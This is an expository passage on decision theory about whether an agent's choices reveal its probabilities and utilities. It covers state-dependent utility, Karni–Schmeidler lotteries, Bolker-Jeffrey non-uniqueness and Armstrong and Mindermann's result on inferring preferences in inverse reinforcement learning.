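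This makes some beliefs harder to measure. The observer can no longer find Bob's probability of rain by comparing bets on rain with lottery tickets, and has to build a fair lottery out of weather events instead. This is possible with temperatures, because the observer can divide them into ranges as narrow as necessary. An election with two candidates supplies only two events, so if the agent would rather bet on one of them, the observer has no other events from the same source to measure the difference with. Ellsberg's three-color urn also fails the uniformity condition, because only the chance of red is known, but Abdellaoui and colleagues note that one can remodel it as a combination of two uniform sources.

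## When the value of an outcome depends on the state

The methods described so far all assume that an outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. Choices among acts cannot confirm this assumption, and without it an observer cannot identify the agent's probabilities.

Nils gives rain a probability of 0.5, and his utility for $x is √x. Vera gives rain a probability of 0.8. Money is worth four times as much to her on dry days, when she goes out and has something to spend it on. Her utility for $x is 0.625√x if it rains and 2.5√x if it stays dry.

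| Act | Expected utility for Nils | Expected utility for Vera |
|---|---|---|
| $100 if it rains, $0 if dry | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 = 5 |
| $0 if it rains, $100 if dry | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 0.2 × 25 = 5 |
| $64 if it rains, $36 if dry | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 |
| $25 for certain | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 | 0.8 × 3.125 + 0.2 × 12.5 = 5 |

Every other act on the weather also has the same expected utility for both of them, so they always make the same choices. Vera has *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the utility of an outcome depends on the state in which it occurs.

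Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general argument. Take an agent who maximizes expected utility with probabilities p and a single utility function u, and let q be any other probabilities that give every state more than zero. Then for every act f, which gives the outcome f(s) in state s,

Σ p(s)u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(f(s))

An agent with beliefs q and utility u(s,x)p(s)/q(s) therefore makes exactly the same choices as an agent with beliefs p and utility u(s,x), where u(s,x) is the utility of outcome x in state s. For Vera, the multipliers p(s)/q(s) are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. An agent who gave rain one chance in a hundred could also choose like Nils, if money in the rain were worth enough to that agent. The choices reveal only the product p(s)u(s,x) for each state.

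Ramsey's method goes wrong with Vera at the first step. She is indifferent to swapping the prizes of a bet on rain, so the observer concludes that rain has a probability of one half. Ramsey's requirement that the event be ethically neutral would exclude this case, since Vera would rather have $100 and a dry day than $100 and a wet one. But she can't choose the weather, so the observer can't learn of this preference from her choices. Baccelli concludes that on this point Ramsey's approach is no better than Savage's.

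### Why the axioms don't exclude this

One of Savage's axioms requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same way whatever event obtains, but this does not rule out the problem. Vera meets the requirement, because multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. She therefore prefers more money to less in any weather.

Another axiom requires that the prize not affect which of two events the agent would rather bet on. For Vera, winning $x on rain adds 0.8 × 0.625√x to a bet's expected utility, and winning it on dry weather adds 0.2 × 2.5√x. Both come to 0.5√x, so she is indifferent between the two bets at any prize.

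Tradeoff Consistency doesn't exclude Vera either, because it requires only that utility steps that are equal in one measurement are equal in every other. If the step from $0 to $25 equals the step from $25 to $100 on a dry day, multiplying both by 0.625 or 2.5 keeps them equal. A gauge compares a step in one state with a step in another, but it reveals only the ratio of two products of probability and utility. Vera's indifference between $100 on rain and $100 on dry weather is therefore compatible with any belief that gives both some chance.

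These conditions fix the shape of the utility function in every state, but the common unit across states is a convention. The uniqueness results in the theorems hold only given that convention. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who makes the same point and adds that the convention does not affect choice.

### Mr. Smith and his wife

The best-known example comes from *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, which the economist Jacques Drèze published in 1987. A man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. His bets on the operation depend both on how likely he thinks she is to survive and on what money would be worth to him if she died.

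Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the husband Mr. Smith and makes him a surgeon who knows the procedure, so his wife has reason to want his opinion before she agrees to it. In the four versions below, $x has a utility of x if she lives, and only his reaction to her death varies.

| If she dies, Mr. Smith would be | Utility of $x then | His probability that she dies | What Savage's method finds |
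|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious | √x | 1/2 | No consistent ranking of events |
| Ascetic, and averse to wealth | −x | 1/3 | A bet on her death is worse than a bet on an impossible event |
| Devastated, with no interest in money | The same for every x | 1/2 | A probability of 0 |
| Downhearted, with half his former pleasure in money | x/2 | 1/2 | A probability of 1/3 |

The cautious Mr. Smith's bets change with the size of the prize. Take an event with a probability of 0.1 that can only happen if his wife survives, such as her surviving and either of two chosen tickets winning a ten-ticket lottery. For $100 he would rather bet on this event than on her death, since 0.1 × 100 is more than 0.5 × √100. For $9 he would rather bet on her death, since 0.1 × 9 is less than 0.5 × √9. The ascetic Mr. Smith never switches, but he prefers less money to more if she dies, which violates the axiom about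 ranking outcomes. In both cases the observer can at least tell that something is wrong.

Both the devastated and the downhearted Mr. Smith satisfy all of Savage's axioms, yet in each case the observer infers a definite probability of death that is too low. If Mrs. Smith relied on the downhearted version's bets, she would believe that he gave her two chances in three of surviving, when he really gives her one in two. According to Baccelli, all that one can safely infer from such bets is that an event has a probability greater than zero if it affects the agent's choices at all.

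Savage replied later that month that Aumann had misdescribed the outcomes in his example. Savage took each outcome to be a sum of money together with the wife's fate, such as "$50 and she has survived". He had used the same idea in *The Foundations of Statistics*, where someone going on a picnic can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Which is worth more depends on whether the picnic is near water, but the value of a swim with friends doesn't depend on that.

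Redescribing the outcomes works better for the picnic than for the operation. Savage's theorem requires acts that give the same outcome in every state, so it would need one that gives Mr. Smith "$50 and she has survived" even if the operation kills his wife. Savage accepted this, and was willing to imagine that the wife dies medically and still returns to her husband in good health. Baccelli objects that the approach creates infinitely many such impossible acts. It also rules out state-dependent utility from the start, although economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health.

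### Small worlds and currencies

Savage had noticed a related difficulty. Any table of acts and states, like the one for the omelet, describes a "small world" that leaves out most of what matters to the agent. In the "grand world", which leaves nothing out, an outcome such as $100 is itself an act, because its consequences depend on prices, health and much else. If those things are connected with the states in the table, the small world may satisfy every axiom and still produce a different probability from the agent's probability in the grand world. Savage thought this was unlikely to mislead an observer, but admitted he had found no workable test for it.

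Schervish, Kadane and Seidenfeld, two statisticians and a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, use currencies to show how easily it can happen. In Baccelli's simple version, the exchange rate depends on the event whose probability the observer wants. Suppose one crown is worth $1 if the event happens and $2 if it doesn't. An agent whose utility is linear in money is indifferent between $100 if the event happens and $100 if it doesn't, so an observer who pays in dollars reports a probability of one half.

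Another observer pays the same agent in crowns. The agent finds 50 crowns if the event doesn't happen as good as 100 crowns if it does, because 50 crowns are worth $100 if it doesn't happen. This observer therefore reports that the event has a probability of one third. Both observers have applied the theorem correctly, but each assumes that their own currency has the same utility in every state. The agent's choices give no reason to prefer one assumption to the other.

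Adding the exchange rate to the description of the outcomes would remove this particular conflict. But the more an outcome includes, the fewer states it can occur in, so the observer eventually has to rely again on Savage's impossible acts, which assign outcomes to states where they cannot occur.

### Asking about hypothetical probabilities

If choices reveal only the product of probability and utility, an observer could recover the utility by asking what the agent would choose if the probabilities were known. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) bases a theorem on this idea. The agent ranks acts twice, once given its actual beliefs and once given a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. A *consistency axiom* links the two rankings by requiring the agent's preferences within each state to be the same in both.

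Suppose an observer asks Nils and Vera what prize on dry weather would be as good as $100 on rain if rain had one chance in two. Nils answers $100 and Vera answers $6.25, since 2.5 × √6.25 equals 0.625 × √100. The square root of 6.25 is a quarter of the square root of 100, so a given prize must give Vera four times as much utility when it is dry. In her real choices she is indifferent between $100 on rain and $100 on dry weather, so she must think rain is four times as likely as dry weather, a probability of 0.8.

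This calculation relies on Vera's answer about what she would choose if she had different beliefs. The observer could instead wait for a day when the forecast gives rain a 50% chance and watch what she chooses, but would then have to assume that she believes the forecast, which her bets couldn't confirm.

Karni and the philosopher Philippe Mongin examined another weakness of the theorem in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000). The observer has to pick the hypothetical distribution, and the axioms don't guarantee that every pick leads to the same subjective probability. If Vera imagined a 90% chance of rain instead, her answers might imply that utility counts only twice as much when it is dry, and the observer would then report a probability of two thirds. Consistency within each state doesn't rule this out, because the relative size of utilities in different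 states can still change with the hypothetical distribution.

### Lotteries over states and prizes

In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), Karni and Schmeidler had already proposed a system that avoids this dependence. The agent ranks lotteries whose prizes are pairs of a state and an ordinary prize. For example, one lottery gives Mr. Smith a 70% chance of "$100 and she lives" and a 30% chance of "$50 and she dies". The lottery specifies the chances of the states, so his own opinion about the operation doesn't affect how he ranks it.

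Their proof separates belief from utility in a few steps:

1. The agent ranks ordinary acts according to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. This gives a number w(s,x) for each outcome in each state, in which belief and utility are still mixed together.
2. The agent ranks the state-prize lotteries according to the same axioms. This gives a utility u(s,x) on a single scale for all states.
3. A consistency axiom requires the two rankings to agree about options that differ in only one state. It follows that w(s,x) = c(s)u(s,x) + d(s), where c(s) and d(s) are constants for each state.
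4. The probability of a state is its multiplier c(s) divided by the sum of all the multipliers.

For the downhearted Mr. Smith, the ranking of acts gives w = 0.5x if his wife lives and w = 0.25x if she dies. The state-prize lotteries give u = x plus the value he places on her survival itself if she lives, and u = 0.5x if she dies. In both states, the coefficient of x in w is 0.5 times its coefficient in u, so the method correctly gives a probability of death of 1/2.

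Anscombe and Aumann's method would put the probability that Mr. Smith's wife dies at 1/3, because he would accept a one-in-three chance of $100 on the roulette wheel in place of $100 if she dies. Karni and Mongin prove that Karni and Schmeidler's system determines a unique probability, which can differ from Anscombe and Aumann's even for an agent whose preferences look the same in every state. They hold that when the two differ, Karni and Schmeidler's probability represents the agent's beliefs. That seems right for Mr. Smith, if his answers about the lotteries are sincere.

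The system can't identify everyone's beliefs. The probabilities are unique if in each state the agent prefers some prize to another when ranking state-prize lotteries. Mr. Smith would be too devastated to care about money if his wife died, so his probability of her death remains unknown. The observer can still tell that the reason is his indifference to money in that state, not certainty that she will live. Someone who cared about money but was certain that she would live would also ignore what a bet paid on her death, but would prefer "$100 and she dies" to "$0 and she dies".

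The lotteries are problematic because the agent must compare options that give the same state different chances. Karni and Schmeidler's example is a football fan who can watch a game at the stadium or on television. The fan can easily say which would be better if there were a 15% chance of rain, and might choose television unless the chance was below 10%. It is stranger to ask whether the fan would prefer the stadium in the rain or television while the sun shines, since nobody will ever offer that choice. Karni and Schmeidler admit that such choices are hard to imagine, but point out that people do sometimes choose between different chances of the same state. For example, a traveler who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land changes their chances of living to various ages.

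Baccelli calls the most extreme of these comparisons "impossible choices", because an agent can't act both on the certainty that Mrs. Smith has survived and on the certainty that she has died. In the 2015 paper, he argues that when the agent has no influence over the states, any complete solution must go beyond choices in this way. Relying on such comparisons brings back the kind of introspective questions Savage wanted to avoid, although the observer still gets some of the evidence from real bets.

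### Agents who can change the chances

Drèze took a different approach, beginning in 1961. In his example, an observer wants to measure how likely an archer thinks he is to hit a target. A bet that pays the archer $100 if he misses gives him a reason to miss on purpose. Economists call this *moral hazard*. It normally makes beliefs harder to infer, but Drèze found that it can also supply the missing information about utility.

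Consider an agent who can give two states probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, or of 0.8 and 0.2, at no cost. When an act pays more in the first state, the agent makes that state more likely. Suppose the observer tries to explain the choices with other probabilities, multiplying utility by k₁ in the first state and k₂ in the second. To keep the products the same, each probability has to be divided by the multiplier for its state, and the results must still add up to one:

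0.5/k₁ + 0.5/k₂ = 1

0.8/k₁ + 0.2/k₂ = 1

Infinitely many pairs of multipliers satisfy the first equation, including Vera's 0.625 and 2.5. Her pair fails the second equation, where it gives 1.36. Only k₁ = k₂ = 1 satisfies both, so the agent's influence over the states rules out the rescaling.

Baccelli proves more generally that no alternative exists if the agent can produce at least as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states. Distributions are linearly independent when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Three distributions over three states aren't always enough, because they may not be independent. In one of his examples, the agent can choose between (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4). Whichever it chooses, the third state is three times as likely as the first. Multiplying utility by 1/2, 1 and 3/2 in the three states then gives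 another set of beliefs that fits equally well, in which the first and third states are always equally likely.

This remedy is unavailable for many of the beliefs that people want to measure. Mr. Smith isn't performing the operation, and an economic forecaster can't choose the inflation rate. Even when the agent can influence the state, Baccelli's result assumes that doing so takes no effort, or always takes the same effort. This assumption fails for an archer who has to concentrate to hit the target but not to miss it.

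Choices also don't show that the agent can influence which state occurs. Baccelli notes that Drèze's agent makes the same choices as an optimist who can't affect the states, has several probability distributions in mind, and judges each act by the distribution most favorable to it. To tell the two apart, an observer needs information beyond the choices, such as whether an archer can influence where the arrow lands.

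An observer could also give up on separating belief from utility. Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, stresses that betting rates may reflect what money is worth in each state as well as how likely the state is. The products of probability and utility are enough to predict many choices, and they are all an insurer needs to price Vera's rain insurance. But Mrs. Smith needs the probabilities themselves, because she wants to know what her husband believes, not how he will bet.

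### Whether the same rescaling affects REU

Buchak's theorem also assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state, so risk-weighted expected utility might have the same problem. Baccelli's 2019 paper argues that theories other than expected utility are less vulnerable to it, although he says most decision theorists think it affects all theories of choice equally. His reason is that under these theories the weights of the states change from one act to another, as they do for agents who can influence the states, even though the agent has no such influence.

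Petra, who values every dollar equally, is an example. Her weights for heads and tails are 2/3 and 1/3 when heads is the worse side, and 1/3 and 2/3 when it is the better side. Rescaling her utilities would require

(2/3)/k₁ + (1/3)/k₂ = 1

(1/3)/k₁ + (2/3)/k₂ = 1

and again only k₁ = k₂ = 1 works. Her bets show this directly. The rate at which she exchanges money on heads for money on tails changes sharply where the two sides pay the same amount. If money were worth four times as much to her on tails, the change would come where heads paid four times as much as tails. The position of this change tells the observer which outcomes on heads and tails she considers equally good, and the choices of an expected utility maximizer contain no such information.

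An example by Schervish and colleagues shows that rescaling can change choices under another rule, which is to minimize the largest possible loss. One option loses 0.5 units of money in state 1 and 2 units in state 2, and another loses 1 unit in both, so the rule selects the second. In a currency whose unit is worth half the original unit in state 1 and twice the original unit in state 2, the first option loses 1 unit in both states, while the second loses 2 units in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. The rule then selects the first. Under expected utility, a change in the probabilities could make up for the new currency, but this rule doesn't use probabilities.

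Baccelli's argument assumes that the utility of an outcome may depend on the state, but not on which act produced it. This is weaker than assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state at all, but choices can't confirm it either. Without it, an observer could rescale utilities separately for every act, and the problem would return in full. The argument also identifies only Petra's decision weights, so the observer still has to use Strong Comparative Probability to separate her belief from her attitude to risk. Baccelli doesn't think the result rescues the attempt to infer beliefs from choices, since it doesn't help with expected utility maximizers. In practice it would also help little with someone whose risk function is close to r(p) = p, because the change in that person's exchange rate would be too small to measure reliably.

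REU can make matters worse. Suppose Mr. Smith has Petra's attitude to risk and thinks the operation has one chance in two of killing his wife. Each dollar is worth the same to him whether she lives or dies, but her survival is worth more than any prize on offer. If he maximized expected utility, her survival would add the same amount to the expected utility of every bet and cancel out when he compared them, so his bets would reveal his true probability of one half. As an REU maximizer, he gives the worse state a weight of two thirds, and her death is the worse state whatever he bets. His bets on the operation therefore look like those of an expected utility maximizer who thinks she has a two-thirds chance of dying. Savage's method inferred a probability of one third for the downhearted Mr. Smith, who held the same belief.

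## Different decision rules that fit the same choices

An observer can't tell Vera and Nils apart by their choices, even though both maximize expected utility. If the observer also allows for other decision rules, many more agents fit the same choices, even when each outcome has the same value in every state.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Lyle Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*. Take Mara, who gives rain a probability of 0.25 and values money dollar for dollar. Now imagine Tess, who also values money dollar for dollar, but whose degree of belief in any event E is

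b(E) = 9p(E) + 1

where p is Mara's probability. Tess believes in rain to degree 3.25, in dry weather to degree 7.75, and in a certainty to degree 10. These numbers aren't probabilities. They exceed 1, and those for rain and dry weather add up to 11 instead of 10.

Tess doesn't maximize expected utility either. For each event, she multiplies the utility of the outcome by her degree of belief, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results:

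V(g) = (b(E₁)u(o₁) − u(o₁)) + … + (b(Eₙ)u(oₙ) − u(oₙ))

A ticket that pays $100 if it rains is worth 3.25 × 100 − 100 = 225 to her, and $25 for certain is worth 10 × 25 − 25 = 225. So she is indifferent between them, as Mara is. They agree because each bracket equals 9p(E)u(o), so V is always nine times Mara's expected utility.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* works through this example and adds several others. An agent could have degrees of belief of 10 to the power p(E), raise each to the power of the outcome's utility, and multiply the results. That agent also chooses like Mara.

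One of the paper's constructions shows that agents with different beliefs and risk attitudes can make the same choices. Suppose Hugo's degree of belief in each event is the square root of Mara's probability, so he believes in rain to degree 0.5 and in dry weather to degree 0.87. He also has Olga's risk function, r(x) = x². Squaring his degrees of belief gives weights of 0.25 for rain and 0.75 for dry weather, which are Mara's probabilities, so he chooses exactly as she does. But Hugo dislikes risk and is overconfident about everything, while Mara is neutral about risk.

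None of this contradicts Savage's or Buchak's uniqueness theorems, which exclude Tess and Hugo by requiring degrees of belief to be probabilities.

### From a representation to a state of mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that such theorems can't tell us what an agent believes or values. Their argument has five steps:

1. A representation theorem proves only that one *can describe* an agent with suitable preferences as an expected utility maximizer.
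2. To learn the agent's actual beliefs and utilities, we need a further assumption that connects them to the numbers in the theorem.
3. This assumption is either an empirical claim or a definition.
4. As an empirical claim, it either conflicts with the evidence or has none to support it.
5. As a definition, it changes the subject.

For the first step, Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes is an expected utility maximizer until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences stay the same, so he still prefers the plan that keeps Irene Adler safe, even though he now wants her in danger and thinks another plan would endanger her. The theorem still assigns him his old beliefs and utilities. To the objection that no mind could work like this, they reply that the objection is itself an assumption of the kind the second step calls for.

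The fourth step covers claims of different strength, the strongest being that the numbers describe real people exactly. This seems to conflict with how people shop. Many will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by including a special taste for bargains in their utility. But if utility includes every such impulse, it becomes whatever remains of preference once we take out belief.

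A weaker claim is that expected utility is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg reply that rank-dependent theories, which include REU, and prospect theory describe people at the same level of abstraction and predict their preferences more accurately than expected utility does. The weakest claim is that the numbers would describe people if their preferences met the axioms. Nobody has studied such people, and their preferences could meet the axioms in many ways, for instance if they had Tess's beliefs and rule or Vera's utilities.

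The alternative is to define an agent's degrees of belief as whatever the theorem assigns. Most people violate the axioms, so on this definition they have no degrees of belief. Anyone who does have them automatically maximizes expected utility, which makes it pointless to advise them to do so.

Meacham and Weisberg think the same gap undermines arguments that people *ought* to maximize expected utility. In their example, Jones would get the most expected utility from drinking the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences match those of a puritan who does maximize expected utility, so they can satisfy every axiom.

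David Christensen tries to close the gap by replacing the connecting assumption with a norm that anyone more confident of B than of A ought to prefer staking a prize on B. Meacham and Weisberg reply that many functions other than probabilities satisfy this norm. For example, turning each p below 1 into 1/(1 − p) − 2 would give Mara a degree of belief of about −0.67 in rain and 2 in dry weather, and she would still bet on dry weather.

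Zynda responds that only the order of an agent's degrees of belief is real. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much, because nobody could then say that an agent finds one thing *much* likelier than another, or that one person is more confident than another. People don't have to think about whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would have to think a little if the choice were between Bush and Dick Cheney being one. The size of the difference in confidence seems to explain why the first choice is easier.

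The critique succeeds against anyone who thinks a theorem alone reveals an agent's beliefs and desires. It is less damaging to an observer who states a model and tests it, as Köbberling and Wakker's conditions allow. The theories that Meacham and Weisberg say fit better also contain beliefs and utilities to measure. But Tess and Hugo would pass every test that Mara passes.

### What identification means to realists and constructivists

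Whether this matters depends on what utilities and probabilities represent. In Buchak's terms, a realist holds that a utility function represents how much an agent values things, which is a fact independent of the agent's preferences, while a constructivist holds that it only summarizes those preferences. The same two views are possible about probability. Buchak thinks constructivism about utility is more popular among contemporary philosophers.

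For a constructivist, a probability is identified if it is the only one that fits the agent's preferences under a rule chosen by convention. Choosing expected utility over Tess's rule is then like choosing Celsius over Fahrenheit, and there is no further fact about whether someone is "really" Mara or Hugo. For a realist, the assumed rule must also be the one that actually connects the agent's beliefs and values to its preferences, which a uniqueness theorem does not show.

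According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. A constructivist about utility can accept this view, rather than identify preferences with behavior, and still think that utilities only summarize the judgments.

Realists also disagree among themselves about which descriptions are rivals. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes these positions:

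| View | Descriptions that mean the same as Mara's |
|---|---|
| Numerical realism | None |
| Scalar realism | Her probabilities multiplied by a positive constant |
| Structural realism | Those, and Tess's and the version with powers of 10 |
| Constructivism | All of those, and ones with Hugo's or Vera's structure |

The paper defends structural realism by comparing belief with length. We normally add the lengths of two sticks laid end to end. If we relabeled every length of m meters as 10 to the power m, we would multiply the labels instead, but the sticks would be the same. Similarly, two descriptions of an agent are equivalent if one fixed rule converts all the beliefs, another converts all the utilities, and the preferences always stay the same.

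Tess passes this test because 9p + 1 converts any of Mara's probabilities into one of Tess's beliefs. Vera fails it when compared with Nils. Her utility for a sum of money depends on the weather and his doesn't, so no single rule converts all his utilities into hers. Hugo also has an attitude to risk, so his degree of belief in rain explains only part of what Mara's explains.

This answers Meacham and Weisberg's worry about Zynda, since a realist can accept that Tess is Mara described in another notation and still hold that differences in confidence have sizes. It doesn't help an observer find out whether someone is like Mara or like Hugo.

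### When the agent ranks propositions

The theories discussed so far let an observer attach any prize to any event. Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't, and Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains its appeal. Savage's theory may require a gamble that brings fine weather if a coin lands heads, although a coin toss can't affect the weather. Savage also treats a swim with friends as an outcome with a fixed value. But its value depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely the swimmer is to drown.

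In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions by how much it would like each to be true. Every proposition has both a probability and a utility. If A and B can't both be true, the utility of "A or B" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

U(A or B) = (p(A)U(A) + p(B)U(B)) / (p(A) + p(B))

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying his axioms always have such a representation, but usually more than one. Set the utility of a proposition that is certain to be true at zero. Then the following probabilities and utilities fit the preferences equally well:

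p′(A) = p(A)(1 + cU(A))

U′(A) = aU(A) / (1 + cU(A))

The constant a must be positive, and c can be any number that keeps 1 + cU(A) above zero for every proposition. If c is positive, propositions the agent likes become more probable and ones it dislikes become less probable. The new utilities offset this change, and U′ always rises with U, so the agent's ranking of propositions stays the same.

Suppose Ines thinks tomorrow will be sunny with a probability of 1/4, cloudy with a probability of 1/2 and rainy with a probability of 1/4, and that these have utilities of 2, 0 and −2. With a = 1 and c = 1/4, the transformation gives the last two columns:

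| Proposition | p | U | p′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 1/4 | 2 | 3/8 | 4/3 |
| Sunny or cloudy | 3/4 | 2/3 | 7/8 | 4/7 |
| Cloudy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sunny or rainy | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cloudy or rainy | 3/4 | −2/3 | 5/8 | −4/5 |
| Rainy | 1/4 | −2 | 1/8 | −4 |

Both pairs of columns rank the six propositions identically. But Ines finds sunshine and rain equally likely on the first description, and sunshine three times as likely as rain on the second. A structural realist would count these as different beliefs, since a probability of 1/4 on the first description becomes 3/8 in one row and 1/8 in another on the second.

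The blog post *Probability is real and value is complex* represents the change as a rotation. It plots each proposition with its probability on one axis and its probability times its utility on the other, then rotates the axes. In the post's example, a traveler chooses between two paths without knowing which of two equally probable worlds they are in. The left path leads to a golden city in one world and a nasty swamp in the other. After a 30-degree rotation, choosing the left path looks like evidence for being in the world with the swamp, but the traveler should still go left.

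In the full theory, such a change alters even the order of the probabilities. Bolker's axioms require infinitely many propositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that two different probability functions on an infinite domain must rank some propositions differently.

Probabilities become unique again if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than zero would then make 1 + cU(A) negative for some proposition A, and with c = 0 the probabilities stay the same and only the unit of utility can change. Broome adds that it is hard to say what preferences must be like for utilities to have no limits; having no best and no worst proposition isn't enough.

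Richer data also help identify an agent's beliefs. Savage gets a unique probability function by asking about gambles that attach any prize to any event, including gambles that are causally impossible. Joyce (1999) instead proves a theorem like Bolker's that starts from an agent's comparisons of likelihood as well as its preferences. If Ines judges sunshine and rain equally likely, the second description is wrong, but that judgment is evidence beyond her preferences.

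### Putting risk into the outcomes

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that expected utility theory can accommodate agents like Olga if the description of an outcome includes the risk the agent took to get it. Olga values a coin toss for $100 at $25. Suppose "$100 from a toss that could have paid nothing" has a utility of 50 for her, while $100 for certain has a utility of 100. The toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 = 25, so Olga is an expected utility maximizer.

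The choices of any risk-weighted expected utility (REU) maximizer also fit expected utility maximization if an outcome's utility can depend on the gamble. If an outcome has probability p and decision weight s in a gamble, its new utility in that gamble is its original utility multiplied by s/p. The p's cancel, so the gamble's expected utility under the new utilities equals its original REU.

Many other redescriptions also fit Olga's choices. For example, winning $100 in the toss could be as good as getting it for certain if losing had a utility of −50, because only the average has to be right. If every gamble has its own set of outcomes, an observer can give all the outcomes of a gamble whatever utility puts that gamble in the right place in the agent's ranking. Any ranking that numbers can represent then maximizes expected utility, so the theory rules out none of these rankings.

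A redescription has content only if it is limited. For the Allais choices, one might say that winning nothing is worse after turning down a guaranteed $1 million, and leave all other outcomes alone. If $0 normally has a utility of 0, $1 million has 1 and $5 million has 2, then choosing the certain million requires

1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.01d

where d is how much worse the disappointment makes winning nothing. So d must be greater than 9. The disappointment would have to be more than nine times as bad as winning $1 million is good.

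Buchak rejects the redescription strategy. She holds that a guarantee is a feature of the whole gamble, so including it in the outcomes mixes how much people want their ends with how they choose to pursue them. She also warns that a theorist who gets an agent's reasons wrong may explain one preference correctly but attribute to the agent other preferences it doesn't have.

One way to test whether people turn down a gamble to avoid disappointment or because they simply want a guarantee is to tell them that, if they gamble and win nothing, they will forget having turned down a sure million. Only those who had been avoiding disappointment should then become more willing to gamble. The test still relies on choices, and it can rule out only the particular redescription that counts disappointment as part of the outcome. Someone could always say that gambling away a guarantee is bad even if one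 forgets it.

To go further, a realist needs evidence other than choices. People can explain their reasons, and experimenters can ask them how bad it feels to win nothing when they had a sure alternative and when they didn't. If the difference is small, a d of more than 9 is implausible. The French students' direct judgments of money offer some support for risk weights, since those judgments agreed with the utilities inferred from choices once the analysis included risk weights. But the students were judging sums of money outside any gamble, so Pettigrew could accept the result.

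There is more evidence about beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg point out that a belief affects emotions such as fear, what a person is willing to assert, and how long they deliberate. If Hugo is really overconfident about everything, he should be too ready to assert either that it will rain or that it will stay dry, even when nothing is at stake. A constructivist can use such evidence to predict what someone will prefer, but doesn't think there is a hidden fact for it to establish.

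### Separating goals from mistakes

Buchak regards Olga's caution as a reasonable way to pursue money, while a defender of expected utility regards it as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't settle questions like this. They study inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to infer people's goals from what they do.

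They describe a person with two components. A *reward function* R scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 by how well it serves the person's goals. A *planner* P turns any reward function into a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (P, R) fits the person if P(R) is the policy the person follows.

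The theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since some planner produces the policy whatever the reward function is. More observation wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. They also apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function consistent with the person's policy would make the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

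Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few extra lines of code are enough to turn the policy into any of three absurd pairs. Suppose Tomas keeps missing his morning train:

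- Tomas has no goals, and his planner produces this behavior regardless.
- Tomas's goal is to do exactly what he does at each moment, and he achieves it perfectly.
- Tomas's goal is to avoid doing what he does at each moment, and he fails perfectly.

All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation could be. The sensible explanation is that Tomas wants to catch the train but underestimates how long it takes to get ready. To construct a rival to it, we can reverse all his goals and replace his planner with one that does for each set of goals what the old planner did for their opposite. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior is the same, and they add almost nothing to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Tomas wants to catch the train or miss it.

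These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language that can express the reversals and other basic operations briefly. This assumption seems reasonable for any ordinary language.

They also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, in which case preferring simplicity would favor a wrong answer. One reason is that a sensible pair must specify the size of every bias. For example, it must explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais choices, participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an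 argument. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair is still about as simple as the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as approximately rational. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The observer could ask Tomas what he wants, but would then be assuming that his answer is a better guide to his goals than his behavior is. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

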